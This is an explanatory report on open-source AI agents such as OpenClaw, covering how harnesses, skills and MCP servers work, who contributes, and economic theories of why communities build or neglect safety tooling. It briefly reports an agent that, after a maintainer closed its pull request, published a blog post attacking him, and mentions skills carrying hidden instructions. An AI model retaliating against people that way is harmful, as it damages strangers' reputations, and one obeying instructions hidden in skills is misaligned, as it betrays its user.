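# Which AI agent capabilities open-source communities build, which they neglect, and what follows for risk

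## Open-source agents, the people who build them, and the question of risk

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. The model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result and picks again until the task is over or somebody stops it. These actions can affect real files, websites and accounts. An agent is open source when anyone may read, copy and change the software around the model. The model itself is often closed, since many people run open-source agents on models they use through a ChatGPT or Claude subscription.

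The volunteers, companies and ordinary users who write and share this software make up the open agent ecosystem. Their choices matter to other people because an agent can do only what its software allows. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Stein (2026) argued that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that tendency leads to a harmful act. For example, a model with no means of sending email can draft a threatening message but can't email it to anyone.

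### One request, step by step

Suppose a woman keeps an open-source agent running on her computer at home. She sends it a WhatsApp message from her phone, asking it to move Thursday's meeting with Daniel to next week and let him know.

Her message goes first to the harness, the program around the model that runs the loop, holds memory and grants permissions. OpenClaw, the best-known open-source agent and this report's running example, is a harness. Franzen (2026) explained in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that its central service, the Gateway, connects users and agents to tools, files and credentials. OpenClaw stores memory in plain text files on the user's own machine, where the harness might find a note that she never takes meetings on Monday mornings. Much of what people like about an agent comes from this layer. All Things Open's *OpenClaw*, an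 article for open-source developers, attributed the project's appeal to everything around the model.

The harness now sends the model a single text containing the request, any useful notes, and lists of available tools and skills. A skill is a shared folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular task. In the usual arrangement, described in *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026), the model first gets only each skill's name and a short description, then selects the one that fits the request and follows its full instructions. The instructions for rescheduling a meeting might be to check both diaries, offer two times, and ask before moving anything with more than five guests. The median skill in the paper's collection was 1,414 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or about a thousand words, which someone who has never programmed could write in an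 afternoon.

To follow the skill, the model has to check the calendar. It can only produce text, so it writes a structured request that names a tool and gives the dates. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a payment. The harness checks that the woman has allowed this tool, then passes the request along.

The calendar tool probably sits in an MCP server, a small program that offers tools to agents through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. The standard reduces duplicate work because one server can work with many agents. It also lets outside developers release tools before large companies do. Stein pointed to an unofficial Google Calendar server that appeared on 5 December 2024 on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Anthropic added a Google Calendar tool to its own product in April 2025, and OpenAI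 did so in August.

The first tool returns a list of appointments and free slots. The model reads the list, then calls a second tool to move the meeting and a third to write to Daniel. Stein sorted tools by their direct effect: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. The diary lookup is perception, and moving the meeting and messaging Daniel are actions. A cautiously designed harness would ask the woman to approve each action before carrying it out. When the model has finished, it writes a short reply, which the harness delivers to her phone.

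She got the calendar server and the skill from a registry, a public catalogue from which users install skills or MCP servers, and she most likely doesn't know the people who wrote them. OpenClaw's registry is ClawHub. Another registry, skills.sh, already listed about 40,000 skills when Ling and colleagues copied its catalogue in February 2026. According to an O'Reilly article on OpenClaw, agents can also write new skills for themselves and keep using them.

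The woman in this example asked for something and waited, but OpenClaw can also act without a request. According to *The Lobster in the Machine*, an article from the United Nations University, the program runs constantly in the background and wakes at regular intervals to check whether anything needs doing.

### OpenClaw, from weekend project to foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. He had spent 13 years building a company that made software for displaying PDF files. He left in 2023 with a reported €100 million sale, then lost interest in programming for a while. He wanted an assistant like OpenClaw for himself, and built the first prototype in an hour. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he "was annoyed that it didn't exist,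 so I just prompted it into existence" (Roytburg, 2026, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*).

The project was first called Clawdbot. After a dispute with Anthropic over the name, which sounds like Anthropic's Claude, Steinberger changed it to Moltbot and soon afterwards to OpenClaw.

OpenClaw drew sudden public attention in the last week of January 2026. Ling and colleagues tracked its stars, the public bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. It was gaining a few hundred a day in the middle of the month, then gained 25,432 on 26 January. The number of new skills added to skills.sh spiked in the same days. Ling and colleagues attributed both spikes to public excitement, and they warned that stars are an imperfect guide to real use. Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents may post, opened that month and grew to more than 1.5 million agent accounts. A company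 called AI.com, whose founder had paid $70 million for the web address, advertised during the Super Bowl and promised an easy and secure version of OpenClaw. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that visitors to the site could only reserve a handle, and thought it looked like vaporware.

Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on the project and handling its legal and security work himself. He told Fridman that he nearly deleted it. On 15 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI, which some critics saw as selling out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same day that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger wrote on his site, steipete.me, that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company but that the prospect did not excite him.

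The foundation is now an American non-profit. By the summer of 2026 it had hired its first full-time staff, ten people from the project's own community. The OpenClaw Foundation's launch post listed the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI as another major one. The foundation promised independence in the post, but this independence is weaker than the word suggests, because Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", while one of the donors pays him a salary. The code's licence offers some protection because it lets anybody reuse the code, so a company that disliked the result could develop its own version.

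Interest has cooled a good deal since its peak in March, as Franzen observed, but development has continued. By 26 August 2026, the project had about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 recorded code changes on GitHub. OpenClaw 2.0 was released a few days later. It is aimed at teams and companies as well as individual users, and it has shared sessions, a new browser interface and stronger protections, some of which are off by default. According to OpenClaw's announcement, 933 people contributed to the release, 569 of them for the first time. The software company Red Hat became a sponsor of the foundation in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), released in October, added full backups and a way for users to discover the skills they have installed.

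### Who does the building

A wide range of outsiders contribute to open-source projects by sending in pull requests, which are proposed edits to the code. Maintainers, the people with authority over a project, then accept, rework or reject them.

Many of the people who build open-source agents are unpaid volunteers. Osawa and Drew found in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* that volunteers still managed the whole project. Even after the foundation began hiring, Steinberger wrote in OpenClaw's security post that most maintainers have day jobs. Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that a good proportion of accepted first-time pull requests came from non-developers with "a specific problem and a need". They had an agent write the code, and a maintainer helped them finish it.

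Other contributors do the work as part of their jobs. Red Hat has a dedicated OpenClaw team that includes a core maintainer. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, supplies full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub. Steinberger is now one of them too. He runs Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on improvements the company and the project share.

Companies also publish tools for their own services, often without working on a harness. Stein's examples include Griffin Bank and Asana, which sells software for managing work. Such a company writes an MCP server so that other people's agents can use its product, much as it might once have written a phone app.

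AI coding agents also write code on behalf of any of these people. *The Clawtributor* (Kip, 2026) is a post by one such agent, which runs on OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) for a man named Ben Welsh. Its first accepted change to the core project was a small fix that shortened long names in a settings screen, which had been spilling into the next column. Four more of its pull requests were waiting for review, including one for a clearer error message when an MCP server fails to start. Josh Lehman, an OpenClaw maintainer, described contributors with several hundred pull requests open at once, who ran what he called automated software factories that searched the project for anything to fix.

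Not every project welcomes contributions from agents. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request from an account that was apparently an OpenClaw agent. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, as Willison recounted.

These groups overlap. Steinberger went from hobbyist to OpenAI employee in three months without changing projects. He also told GitHub about a company that used an automated pull request to promote its own product, so the author was both a business and a machine. A headline figure such as 933 contributors therefore doesn't show how many were paid by an employer for the work, or how many of the accounts belonged to agents.

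### Capabilities and safety tooling

A capability here is anything an agent's software lets it do, such as reading a calendar, steering a web browser or sending cryptocurrency. Safety tooling is software that tests, limits, watches or repairs agents. For the woman with the Thursday meeting, it could be a harness that asks for her approval before the agent writes to Daniel, or a scanner that checks the rescheduling skill for hidden instructions before she installs it. She could also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, so that a mistake with the calendar could not spread to her tax records.

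Some software, which people in the field call dual-use, belongs on both sides of that line. For example, OpenAI gave the OpenClaw project a program called Codex Security, which finds security flaws and fixes them. It is a useful safety tool for OpenClaw's maintainers, but finding a flaw in a program is also the first step in breaking into it. Anyone who counts safety tools has to decide how to classify such software, and careful people could disagree.

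The order in which agent capabilities arrive may matter as much as their number. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection is ready when the danger comes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*.

For open-source agents, that would mean having good scanners and sandboxes in common use before, say, payment tools spread widely. But no manager can order 933 contributors to write a scanner, and most of them joined to work on something else. So it helps to know why people choose one piece of work over another, which researchers disagree about. One view, from the study of user innovation (people making products to use, with no plan to sell them), is that communities build what their own members need. A rival view is that people choose work for its rewards, whether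 enjoyment, reputation, a salary or an employer's commercial advantage.

A second dispute is over whether safety tooling falls behind. Pessimists expect it to, because the person who builds a protection often gets little of the benefit. Optimists expect open communities to build their own defences, because the people who run these agents are also the ones who suffer when the agents go wrong.

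## The view that communities build what their own members need

Eric von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) gives the fullest statement of the idea that people build what they need. Von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, sorted the people who might improve a product by how they expect to gain from it. Users expect to gain by using the product, and manufacturers by selling it. A firm can be either. Boeing manufactures aeroplanes, but it is a user of the machine tools in its factories. Asana is a manufacturer when it publishes an MCP server for its customers, but its staff would be users if they wrote a skill for sorting their own email.

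Economists had mostly expected manufacturers to develop new products, since they can spread the cost of development over many buyers. Von Hippel collected evidence that users often develop them first. In eight fields, from surgical equipment to mountain bikes, about 10% to 40% of the users surveyed had developed or modified a product for themselves. These figures are probably too high, as he acknowledged, because researchers had mostly surveyed keen users, and people who have invented something are more willing to answer a questionnaire about inventing.

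### Lead users and sticky information

Most of the inventing in these studies came from lead users, who have a need before most other people do and gain a lot from meeting it. In Hawaii in 1978, a group of windsurfers were competing to jump higher off the waves but kept losing their boards in mid-air. One of them, Larry Stanley, remembered an experimental board with foot straps and tried jumping with it. Within two days, several of the group's boards had straps. Windsurfers elsewhere had no use for them yet because they weren't jumping, but manufacturers later built such features into a large share of the boards they sold.

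Glen Urban and von Hippel tested the idea by surveying people from 136 firms at a trade show for software that designs circuit boards. Boards were getting denser every year, so the firms making the densest ones had already met problems that the others would meet later. At 38 firms, the boards were dense and the staff were unhappy with the software on sale. Of these firms, 87% had written or modified their own, compared with 1% of the other 98. Steinberger was in a similar position to the staff at those 38 firms, since he wanted an AI assistant and was annoyed that it didn't exist.

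Asking lead users what they need may not tell a company enough to make it for them, because much of what users know is sticky, von Hippel's term for information that is hard to transfer from the people who have it to the people who could apply it. He and Marcie Tyre studied a camera-guided robot arm that placed components on circuit boards. It worked in the laboratory but failed in the factory. The engineers had tested it only on green sample boards, but some of the factory's boards were light yellow, and the camera could not pick out the metal markings against yellow. The factory's staff knew that the colours varied but didn't realise this would matter to the engineers, who didn't think to ask.

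The woman rescheduling her Thursday meeting has this kind of knowledge. She never takes meetings on Monday mornings, and she may have a dozen similar habits that she would mention only after an agent got one wrong.

Because users and manufacturers know different things, they tend to make different improvements. William Riggs and von Hippel traced 64 improvements to two types of scientific instrument. Users made 82% of those that let an instrument do something new, but only 13% of those that made it more convenient or reliable. A later study of stock-control systems at Seven-Eleven Japan allowed for differences in profit, which might have explained the gap, and still found that users did more of the design work where it depended on knowing their needs.

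The 13% figure is a reason to doubt that users will supply safety tooling, because much of that tooling makes an agent do its existing job more dependably.

### When a user builds

Users with unusual needs often meet those needs themselves instead of paying somebody else to do it, and Sarah Slaughter's study of house builders, which von Hippel retold, shows why. The builders used wall panels made of two sheets of plywood with foam between them. One builder needed to run a wire to a light switch in the middle of a panel without cutting into the surface and weakening it. He fixed an electrically heated wire to the end of a pole and pushed it through the foam to melt a channel. This took an hour and cost $40. The builders' inventions cost $153 on average, while waiting for a manufacturer to deliver the same solution would have cost more than $12,000 in delays.

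In such cases, a user builds a tool when its benefit to them, not counting any benefit to others, exceeds the cost of building it. If the tool is worth *V* to the user and takes *h* hours to build at a wage of *W*, the user builds it when *V* > *Wh*.

Carliss Baldwin and von Hippel worked out when a company will step in. Their model is easier to follow with dollar amounts, which are invented here but keep the proportions of their own illustration. Suppose that a tool takes $500 of a programmer's time, whoever employs the programmer. A company can't charge more than $500 for it, because at a higher price each customer would build the tool instead. The company also spends $5,000 on setting up the business and $125 on dealing with each customer. With *N* customers, it makes a profit if

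*N* × ($500 − $125) > $500 + $5,000

which requires at least 15 customers. If the tool has between two and fourteen potential buyers, no company will sell it, and each of them has to build the same thing separately unless they share.

The rule gives stranger results when people's needs differ. For example, 1,000 people might run the same agent, and three possible tools might each cost $500 to build.

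| Tool | Who would gain | Largest gain to one person | Total gain | Does a user build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tide times for one small harbour | 1 person, by $700 | $700 | $700 | Yes |
| Calendar access | 3 people by $800 each, 600 people by $40 each | $800 | $26,400 | Yes |
| An installer that needs no typed commands | 1,000 people, by $60 each | $60 | $60,000 | No |

On this view, only the largest gain to a single person determines whether a tool gets built. One sailor gets her tide times, while nobody builds the installer, although it is worth 120 times its cost, because no one person gains enough from it. Calendar access gets built because three people want it badly, and the 600 people with a mild wish for it benefit too. Pessimists about safety tooling rely on this result, since many protections help a great many people a little.

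A company could supply the installer if it could serve customers cheaply. If it charged a thousand people $50 each and spent $5 serving each one, it would have $45,000 left to cover $5,500 in other costs. But it would first have to know that a thousand people wanted an installer. Von Hippel (2017) argued in *Free Innovation* that users tend to start earlier because they need to understand only their own needs, whereas a company often waits for signs of a market.

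### Why users give their work away

The rule explains why the three calendar enthusiasts would build a tool, but not why they would share it with 600 strangers. Von Hippel, in *Open Source Software Projects as User Innovation Networks*, argued that giving software away often benefits a user more than selling it or keeping it secret. Selling it would mean finding customers and protecting the code from copying, which is a lot of work for a small program. Keeping it secret achieves little if somebody else is willing to publish a similar program. If the user publishes it, strangers may find and fix its faults, and if the project adds the code to its official version, other people will help maintain it.

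How much people lose by sharing their work depends on whether those who copy it are rivals. Town libraries serve different towns, so one library loses nothing when another copies its software. Von Hippel and two colleagues studied changes that Australian libraries had made to their computerised catalogues and found that the libraries had shared 56% of them. Those that hadn't shared said they had no convenient place to do it, or thought their changes were too specialised to interest anybody. GitHub and ClawHub give people who build agents a convenient place to share. They may also make people less reluctant to share specialised work, since putting an obscure skill on a registry takes little effort even if few people ever install it.

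Sharing matters all the more because most users have only one important innovation to share. Von Hippel counted the major innovations that individual users had made in four samples: two of scientific instruments, one of industrial process equipment and one of sports equipment. Of the 78 users whose output he could count, 74 had made exactly one major innovation, and the most prolific had made six. He concluded that communities are valuable because they gather contributions that would otherwise stay scattered.

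OpenClaw 2.0 looks like a community of this sort, since 569 of its 933 contributors were contributing for the first time. The comparison is loose, though, because von Hippel counted only major innovations, and a first contribution to OpenClaw might be a corrected spelling. The project also has contributors with several hundred pull requests open at once, unlike anyone in his samples.

### Webmasters who built their own security

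The closest precedent for safety tooling in this research is a 2003 study of Apache, an open-source program that delivers web pages and ran about two-thirds of the world's websites at the time. Nikolaus Franke and von Hippel surveyed webmasters, whose jobs included keeping intruders out of their employers' sites, about 45 security functions, such as checking a visitor's identity. They recruited the webmasters from two online forums, one of which attracted more skilled programmers.

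The webmasters wanted very different things. Franke and von Hippel measured this difference at 0.98 on a scale where 0 means that everybody has identical needs and 1 means that needs show no tendency to cluster. Nearly half of the webmasters added needs that were missing from the list, for a total of 92 distinct functions.

About 19% of the webmasters had modified Apache's security to suit themselves. Among those skilled enough to do this, the 18 who had made changes were more satisfied than the 44 who hadn't, by 4.3 to 2.6 on a scale from −21 to 21. They were clearly more satisfied with the functions for checking visitors' identities and for online shopping, but both groups' satisfaction with a set of miscellaneous security functions was 3.9.

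Even the webmasters who made changes were far from fully satisfied, and the build-or-buy rule explains why they stopped. Franke and von Hippel asked webmasters how much they would pay to have every function work as they wished, then cut the answers by 80% because people exaggerate when no money changes hands. The total came to about $700,000 for 137 webmasters, or roughly $5,200 each. The webmasters' estimates of the work involved came to 8,938 days. Each day of programming would therefore have produced about $80 of benefit, less than a skilled programmer earned.

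The study is good evidence that users will build security features when they need them, but weaker evidence about people who run agents at home. The webmasters were paid to worry about intruders, and a break-in would have hurt their employers. Franke and von Hippel also measured the webmasters' satisfaction rather than their websites' resistance to attack, so a satisfied webmaster's site could still have been insecure.

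### A calendar server, four months early

The unofficial Google Calendar server that Stein found on GitHub, which appeared months before Anthropic's and OpenAI's own calendar tools, is a small example of the same process in agent tools. Stein used it to show that public tools can give early warning of what agents will soon do more widely, but it also fits the description of lead-user work. Stein's records of MCP servers begin in November 2024, the month before this one appeared, so its developer was among the first people who could have had a use for one. The server also took little work to build, because Google already let outside programs read and change its calendars, and the server only had to pass requests between two existing systems.

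Anthropic and OpenAI surely knew that their customers had diaries, but a company can know about a need and still not meet it. In the library study, von Hippel and his colleagues showed the libraries' changes to development managers at two companies that sold catalogue systems. The managers judged about 70% of the changes to be of at least medium commercial importance, but said their firms had usually known about the need already. The firms had not acted because meeting a need that only a few customers have may not repay the cost.

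A company also has to do more than a user who writes software for personal use. Somebody who writes their own calendar server can put up with crashes and risks losing only their own meetings. A company's customers expect the tool to work on the first day and expect help when it doesn't. Under American law, they may also have a claim against the company if a faulty design costs them money. Von Hippel argued that these burdens raise the price of a manufacturer's version and delay it, even when the manufacturer's programmers are just as good.

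The case is limited evidence. Stein did not investigate why the author wrote the server, and it could have been for practice or attention. One example also can't show how often outsiders beat the large companies. The gap might even have had a more mundane cause, such as a long security review at Anthropic.

### What the account predicts for agents

If von Hippel is right, the people able to build agent tools should build the ones they need first. Tools for programmers should therefore come early, since programmers notice what a coding agent lacks as they work and can fix it themselves. Von Hippel quoted the open-source programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote that good software starts with "scratching a developer's personal itch". Software tools are the most common category in Stein's counts of what people have published, but this only weakly supports the theory, because AI models are also unusually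 good at programming.

If communities build what their own members need, tools for people who can't program should come late. A bookkeeper may know exactly what she wants an agent to do with her receipts but be unable to build it. The delay should shrink as building gets easier. An O'Reilly essay on MCP and skills predicted this, because people can write a skill in plain language to solve problems that few others share. OpenClaw has accepted pull requests from non-developers, which is an early sign of this change.

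The view's most important prediction for safety is that people will build protection against their own losses before they build protection for anybody else. Users in von Hippel's sports studies invented safety equipment for risks they faced themselves, including an emergency ejection system for gliders and a suit of armour for mountain biking. The biker wanted the armour in order to attempt harder stunts, so not all of the benefit was added safety. Von Hippel also described Nightscout, which sends a diabetic child's blood-sugar readings to a parent's phone or watch. Many of the engineers who built it had diabetic children, and the monitor on sale could not send its readings over the internet.

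If communities build what their own members need, we should expect them to build backups, spending limits and sandboxes for the owner's files well before tools that stop an agent from bothering strangers. When an agent published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, the harm was to him, not the agent's owner, so the owner had little reason to work on preventing a repeat.

Making owners pay for harm to strangers would give them a reason to prevent it, though it might also discourage them from building at all. Von Hippel reported Christian Lüthje's finding that surgeons in German university clinics were less likely to invent equipment if they worried about legal liability. It would count strongly against the theory if agent communities protected strangers as readily as they protect themselves.

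### Builders who don't use what they build

The main objection is that many contributors have no use for their own contributions. In a survey of 684 open-source programmers that von Hippel cited, only 58% said that needing the code was one of their three main reasons for writing it. Agents probably make this more common, because someone who sets an automated system to search OpenClaw for faults may never have run into any of the faults it finds.

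Von Hippel replied by widening what counts as a benefit. People who like crosswords don't want a completed one, because they enjoy the solving. Similarly, a programmer may find the work worthwhile for the pleasure of writing code or for what it teaches. *Innovation by User Communities*, von Hippel's 2001 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, even suggested that the cost of innovating can be negative for people who enjoy it. These benefits also help explain why people contribute when they could wait for a free copy, since those who only download the finished tool miss the fun and the learning.

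The reply saves the rule by counting pleasure as well as use, but this makes the rule much less informative. If only use counts, the rule predicts that a community will build the tools its members need, but once pleasure also counts, almost any tool fits the rule, including one that nobody needs. Need and pleasure do lead to different predictions about dull work. A person who needs a tedious fix has a reason to write it, while a person who programs for fun will find something more interesting to do.

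## The view that rewards decide: enjoyment, reputation, pay and company strategy

Researchers have been asking open-source contributors why they contribute since about 2000, and needing the software has always been one answer among several. People also enjoy the work, learn from it, hope it will get them a better job, or have an employer who pays them to do it. If these rewards decide what people work on, how much safety tooling gets built depends on whether building it is enjoyable, impresses others or helps a company's business.

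### What contributors say about their motives

Von Hippel's 58% figure comes from Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf's survey of 684 programmers. *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005) reports that about 45% of them chose intellectual stimulation as one of their three main reasons for contributing, 41% chose improving their skills, and about a third chose needing the software for work. Needing it outside work was a separate option. The 58% counts everyone who chose either kind of need, which moves need from third place to first.

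In *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021) put similar questions to 242 contributors in the summer of 2020. Most were recruited through social media, and 61% were unpaid. This time learning ranked highest, with 93% agreeing that they contributed to improve their skills. About nine in ten agreed that contributing was fun, and two thirds agreed that it helped their careers, but only 28% mentioned pay.

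Gerosa and colleagues compared the order of the ten reasons that appeared in both surveys. Reputation had risen from last place to fifth, and liking one's team from seventh to third. Needing the software for work had dropped from third to seventh. They concluded that "scratching one's own itch" mattered less than it used to.

The problem with this conclusion is that Lakhani and Wolf made people choose three reasons, while Gerosa and colleagues let them agree with as many as they liked. Many people might care mildly about reputation, and a motive like that will do much better when people can agree with every reason than when they can pick only three.

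Another survey from 2020 did make people choose. The Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects, ran it with Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science. Nagle, Wheeler and colleagues (2020), in *FOSSコントリビューター調査レポート (2020年度版)*, the Japanese edition of the survey report, counted how often each of ten motives came in somebody's top three:

| Motive | Times in top three | Times in bottom three |
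|---|---|---|
| Needed a feature or fix | 278 | 123 |
| Enjoys learning | 276 | 62 |
| Wants creative, challenging or enjoyable work | 222 | 96 |
| Uses open software, so feels they should contribute | 205 | 110 |
| Believes in the mission of open software | 184 | 128 |
| Likes helping others | 154 | 117 |
| Receives pay for it | 99 | 326 |
| Likes working with the community | 89 | 133 |
| Hopes to advance a career | 83 | 252 |
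| Values recognition from peers | 38 | 216 |

Nagle and colleagues found that need ranked first among contributors' motives and recognition last, in the same year that Gerosa and colleagues found need falling and reputation rising. The two groups sampled different people, since Nagle and colleagues deliberately emailed contributors to the most widely used projects. Even so, the apparent decline of need since 2005 may be due in large part to how the question was worded.

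Changes in people's motives during their time in open source are more convincing. Gerosa and colleagues asked respondents why they had started contributing and why they continued, before showing them a list of motives. Using the software themselves was the most common reason for starting, at 29%, but only 22% gave it as a reason for continuing. Fun rose from 9% to 19%, helping others from 18% to 27%, and reputation from 4% to 11%. Respondents were recalling reasons that might have been decades old, and the survey missed people who had quit. Still, it seems plausible that people come to fix a bug and stay because they enjoy contributing.

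The rewards that mattered also varied with experience. Of the 63 respondents with three years or less in open source, 12 continued for career reasons and four for pay. Of the 65 with at least 15 years, one continued for career reasons and 16 for pay.

The most recent survey, *What Motivates Whom?* (Nirmani, Khalajzadeh and colleagues, 2026), covered 123 people who had contributed to open source and 85 software practitioners who never had, most of them recruited through a website that pays people to answer surveys. Respondents rated seven motives from "not at all" to "extremely" important. Nearly every group of newcomers rated learning highest. Experienced respondents gave their top ratings to learning, career, enjoyment and helping others.

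In the experienced group, 70% of those aged 18 to 24 rated career advancement as very or extremely important, compared with 34% of those aged 35 and over. Again, few contributors rated pay highly. Only 30% of core contributors did, and less involved contributors valued it even less.

Nirmani and colleagues did not list needing the software as a motive, so their survey can't show whether need still ranks above learning. Because they surveyed each person only once, the differences between newcomers and long-time contributors may not reflect changes in any individual over time.

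Their most useful finding for agents is that both newcomers and experienced contributors, whatever their motives, preferred to join projects less than three years old and still in active development. Most also favoured projects with fewer than 50 contributors, although people who contributed for enjoyment often didn't mind the size. Almost every agent project is now young enough to benefit from the preference for young projects, but this will help less in a few years, when today's popular harnesses are old and still need maintenance.

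All of these surveys depend on people describing themselves accurately, and Amit and Feitelson (2024) found reasons to doubt that they do. For *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development*, 521 developers completed a questionnaire. Some supplied their GitHub profiles, so Amit and Feitelson could compare their answers with their actual work. The developers overestimated the quality of their code, how well they documented it and how much they produced. People who overrate their own work may also understate how much they want to be admired.

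Amit and Feitelson tested 11 motives and found that no single motive was enough to predict whether someone was highly motivated. The motives were only weakly related to one another, but together they predicted motivation well. A contributor to OpenClaw could easily want a working calendar, enjoy the programming and hope that a recruiter notices their work.

### Work that other people can see

*Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, is the best-known account of how career hopes affect unpaid programming. A contributor gives up time and gets some immediate benefits, such as a working feature or an enjoyable evening, and some later ones, including a better job, easier access to investors and the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole called the hope of these later benefits the signalling incentive, because the work signals the person's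 ability.

They argued that this incentive is strongest when the right people can see the work, when effort strongly affects the result, and when the result reveals talent. Open source does well on all three. On GitHub, anybody can see who wrote the code, how hard the problem was and whether the solution worked, whereas outsiders usually can't tell which employee wrote the clever part of a company's product.

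Signalling can be added to the rule from the user-innovation research, in which a person builds a tool when its value to them, *V*, exceeds the cost of their time, *Wh*. If *E* is the enjoyment they get from the work and *S* is the value they expect from being noticed, they build it when

*V* + *E* + *S* > *Wh*

Suppose two tasks would each take $500 worth of a programmer's time (all amounts are invented). The first is building a tool that lets an agent steer a web browser. The programmer would get $100 of use and $150 of enjoyment from it, and she sees a 1% chance that it will lead to a job paying $30,000 more, which is worth $300. The total is $550, so she builds it. The second task is checking, after each update, that the agent still asks for approval before it sends a message. This would save her $300 worth of embarrassment, but the work is tedious, which counts as −$100 of enjoyment,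 and no employer will hear of it. The total is $200, so she doesn't do it, even though it would be three times as useful to her as the browser tool.

Signalling can also lead people to build some useful tools that nobody needs enough to build for their own use. In the earlier example of an installer worth $60 each to 1,000 people, no single person gained enough to cover the $500 cost. But if being known as the installer's author is worth another $450 to one of them, that person gains $510 and has reason to build it. Reputation is unusual among an individual's rewards because it grows with the number of people who benefit.

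The signalling argument implies that communities will neglect work that leaves others nothing to admire, but not safety tooling in general. A scanner that catches harmful skills could earn its author a reputation if people use it and know who wrote it. But when a reviewer reads a proposed change carefully and finds nothing wrong, others see only an approval. Similarly, when a permission check works, there is no incident to notice, while someone who breaks through it has material for a good conference talk.

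Much of the work of running a project is also hard to see. *The Labor of Maintaining and Scaling Free and Open-Source Software Projects* (Geiger, Howard and Irani, 2021) described open source as being as much about maintaining a communal project as maintaining code. An employer who reads a maintainer's code won't see that she calmed an argument or talked a beginner out of a bad idea.

Some evidence suggests that the signal reaches employers. In the survey by Nagle and colleagues, 56% of respondents said that taking part in open source had been at least somewhat important in getting their current job, while 33% said it hadn't been important at all. About 55% thought it had helped their pay or future prospects. But respondents were giving opinions about hiring decisions that other people made, and they may be biased in favor of their own hobby.

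Career ranked surprisingly low among the motives in the same survey. Some respondents may have been reluctant to admit to ambition, and others may have got a job through their work without planning to. What a project did for someone's career is a poor guide to why they started it. Steinberger's job at OpenAI looks like a clear case of a project signalling skill to an employer, but he had already sold a company and built OpenClaw because he wanted to use it.

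### Volunteers who answer strangers' questions

Some people do work that is neither enjoyable nor impressive, such as answering beginners' questions about configuring a web server. Lakhani and von Hippel studied this in *How Open Source Software Works* (2003). On a public forum for users of Apache, the web server program, volunteers answered strangers' questions for free. The system worked well, although the work brought little prestige.

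Lakhani and von Hippel explained this by separating reading from answering. Helpers spent nearly all their time reading other people's questions and answers, which they did for their own benefit, to learn about problems they might meet themselves. Sometimes they came across a question they already knew the answer to, and typing it out took a few minutes. The researchers estimated that 98% of the effort benefited the helpers directly through learning, so they gave away only the other 2%.

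This result is encouraging for some kinds of safety work. Someone who doesn't want a calendar skill to leak her diary might read it line by line before installing it. If she finds a hidden instruction, warning other users takes only another minute, because she has already done the hard part for herself. A registry with an obvious place to leave such warnings might collect many of them.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to a full security audit of a large harness. Few users would read the whole program for their own benefit, so the audit would take days of work that the auditor wouldn't otherwise do. The Apache forum shows that volunteers will do dull work when somebody can divide it into small tasks alongside something they already want to do.

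### About 2% of the time on security

The 2020 survey by the Linux Foundation and Harvard is the most direct evidence on how contributors feel about security work. The Linux Foundation wanted to learn how to encourage better maintenance and security in the most widely used projects. The researchers emailed contributors to those projects and invited anyone else in open source to take part. They analysed answers from 1,196 people, 603 of whom finished the questionnaire. About 91% of respondents were men, most lived in Europe or North America, and three quarters had full-time jobs.

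The main result, as the Linux Foundation (2020) announced it, was that respondents spent an average of 2.27% of their contribution time on security and showed little desire to spend more. *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation*, a blog post by admin (2021), quotes a passage from the report that puts the share they would have liked to spend only 0.06% higher. For somebody who contributes ten hours a week, 2.27% is just under 14 minutes, and the desired increase is about 20 seconds if the 0.06% means percentage points.

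One respondent called security "a soul-withering chore" better left to "lawyers and process freaks", and another found it "insufferably boring". TechRepublic reported these comments, and a mailing list reposted them under the title *Open Source Developers Say Securing Their Code Is 'Insufferably Boring' and 'Soul-Withering'*.

The blogger couldn't reproduce the exact figures from the survey data and found no explanation of the calculation in the report. He asked the Linux Foundation how it had calculated them and had no answer three weeks later. The evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 2.27%, though the true figure would be high only if the error were very large.

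In the passage the blogger quoted, the figure covers time spent "responding to security issues", which is only part of the work that makes software safer. A programmer who designs a feature carefully from the start might count those hours as ordinary development, and so might someone whose whole project is a security scanner. The survey is good evidence that people don't enjoy dealing with security problems in software they wrote for another purpose, but much weaker evidence about how many safety tools a community will produce.

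Respondents cared about the results of security work but wanted somebody else to do it. When asked what outsiders could most usefully contribute, they mentioned fixes for bugs and security flaws, free security audits, and easy ways to add security tools to the automatic checks that run on new code. Lack of training may have been part of the reason, since 86% had formal training in software development but only 40% had any in secure development.

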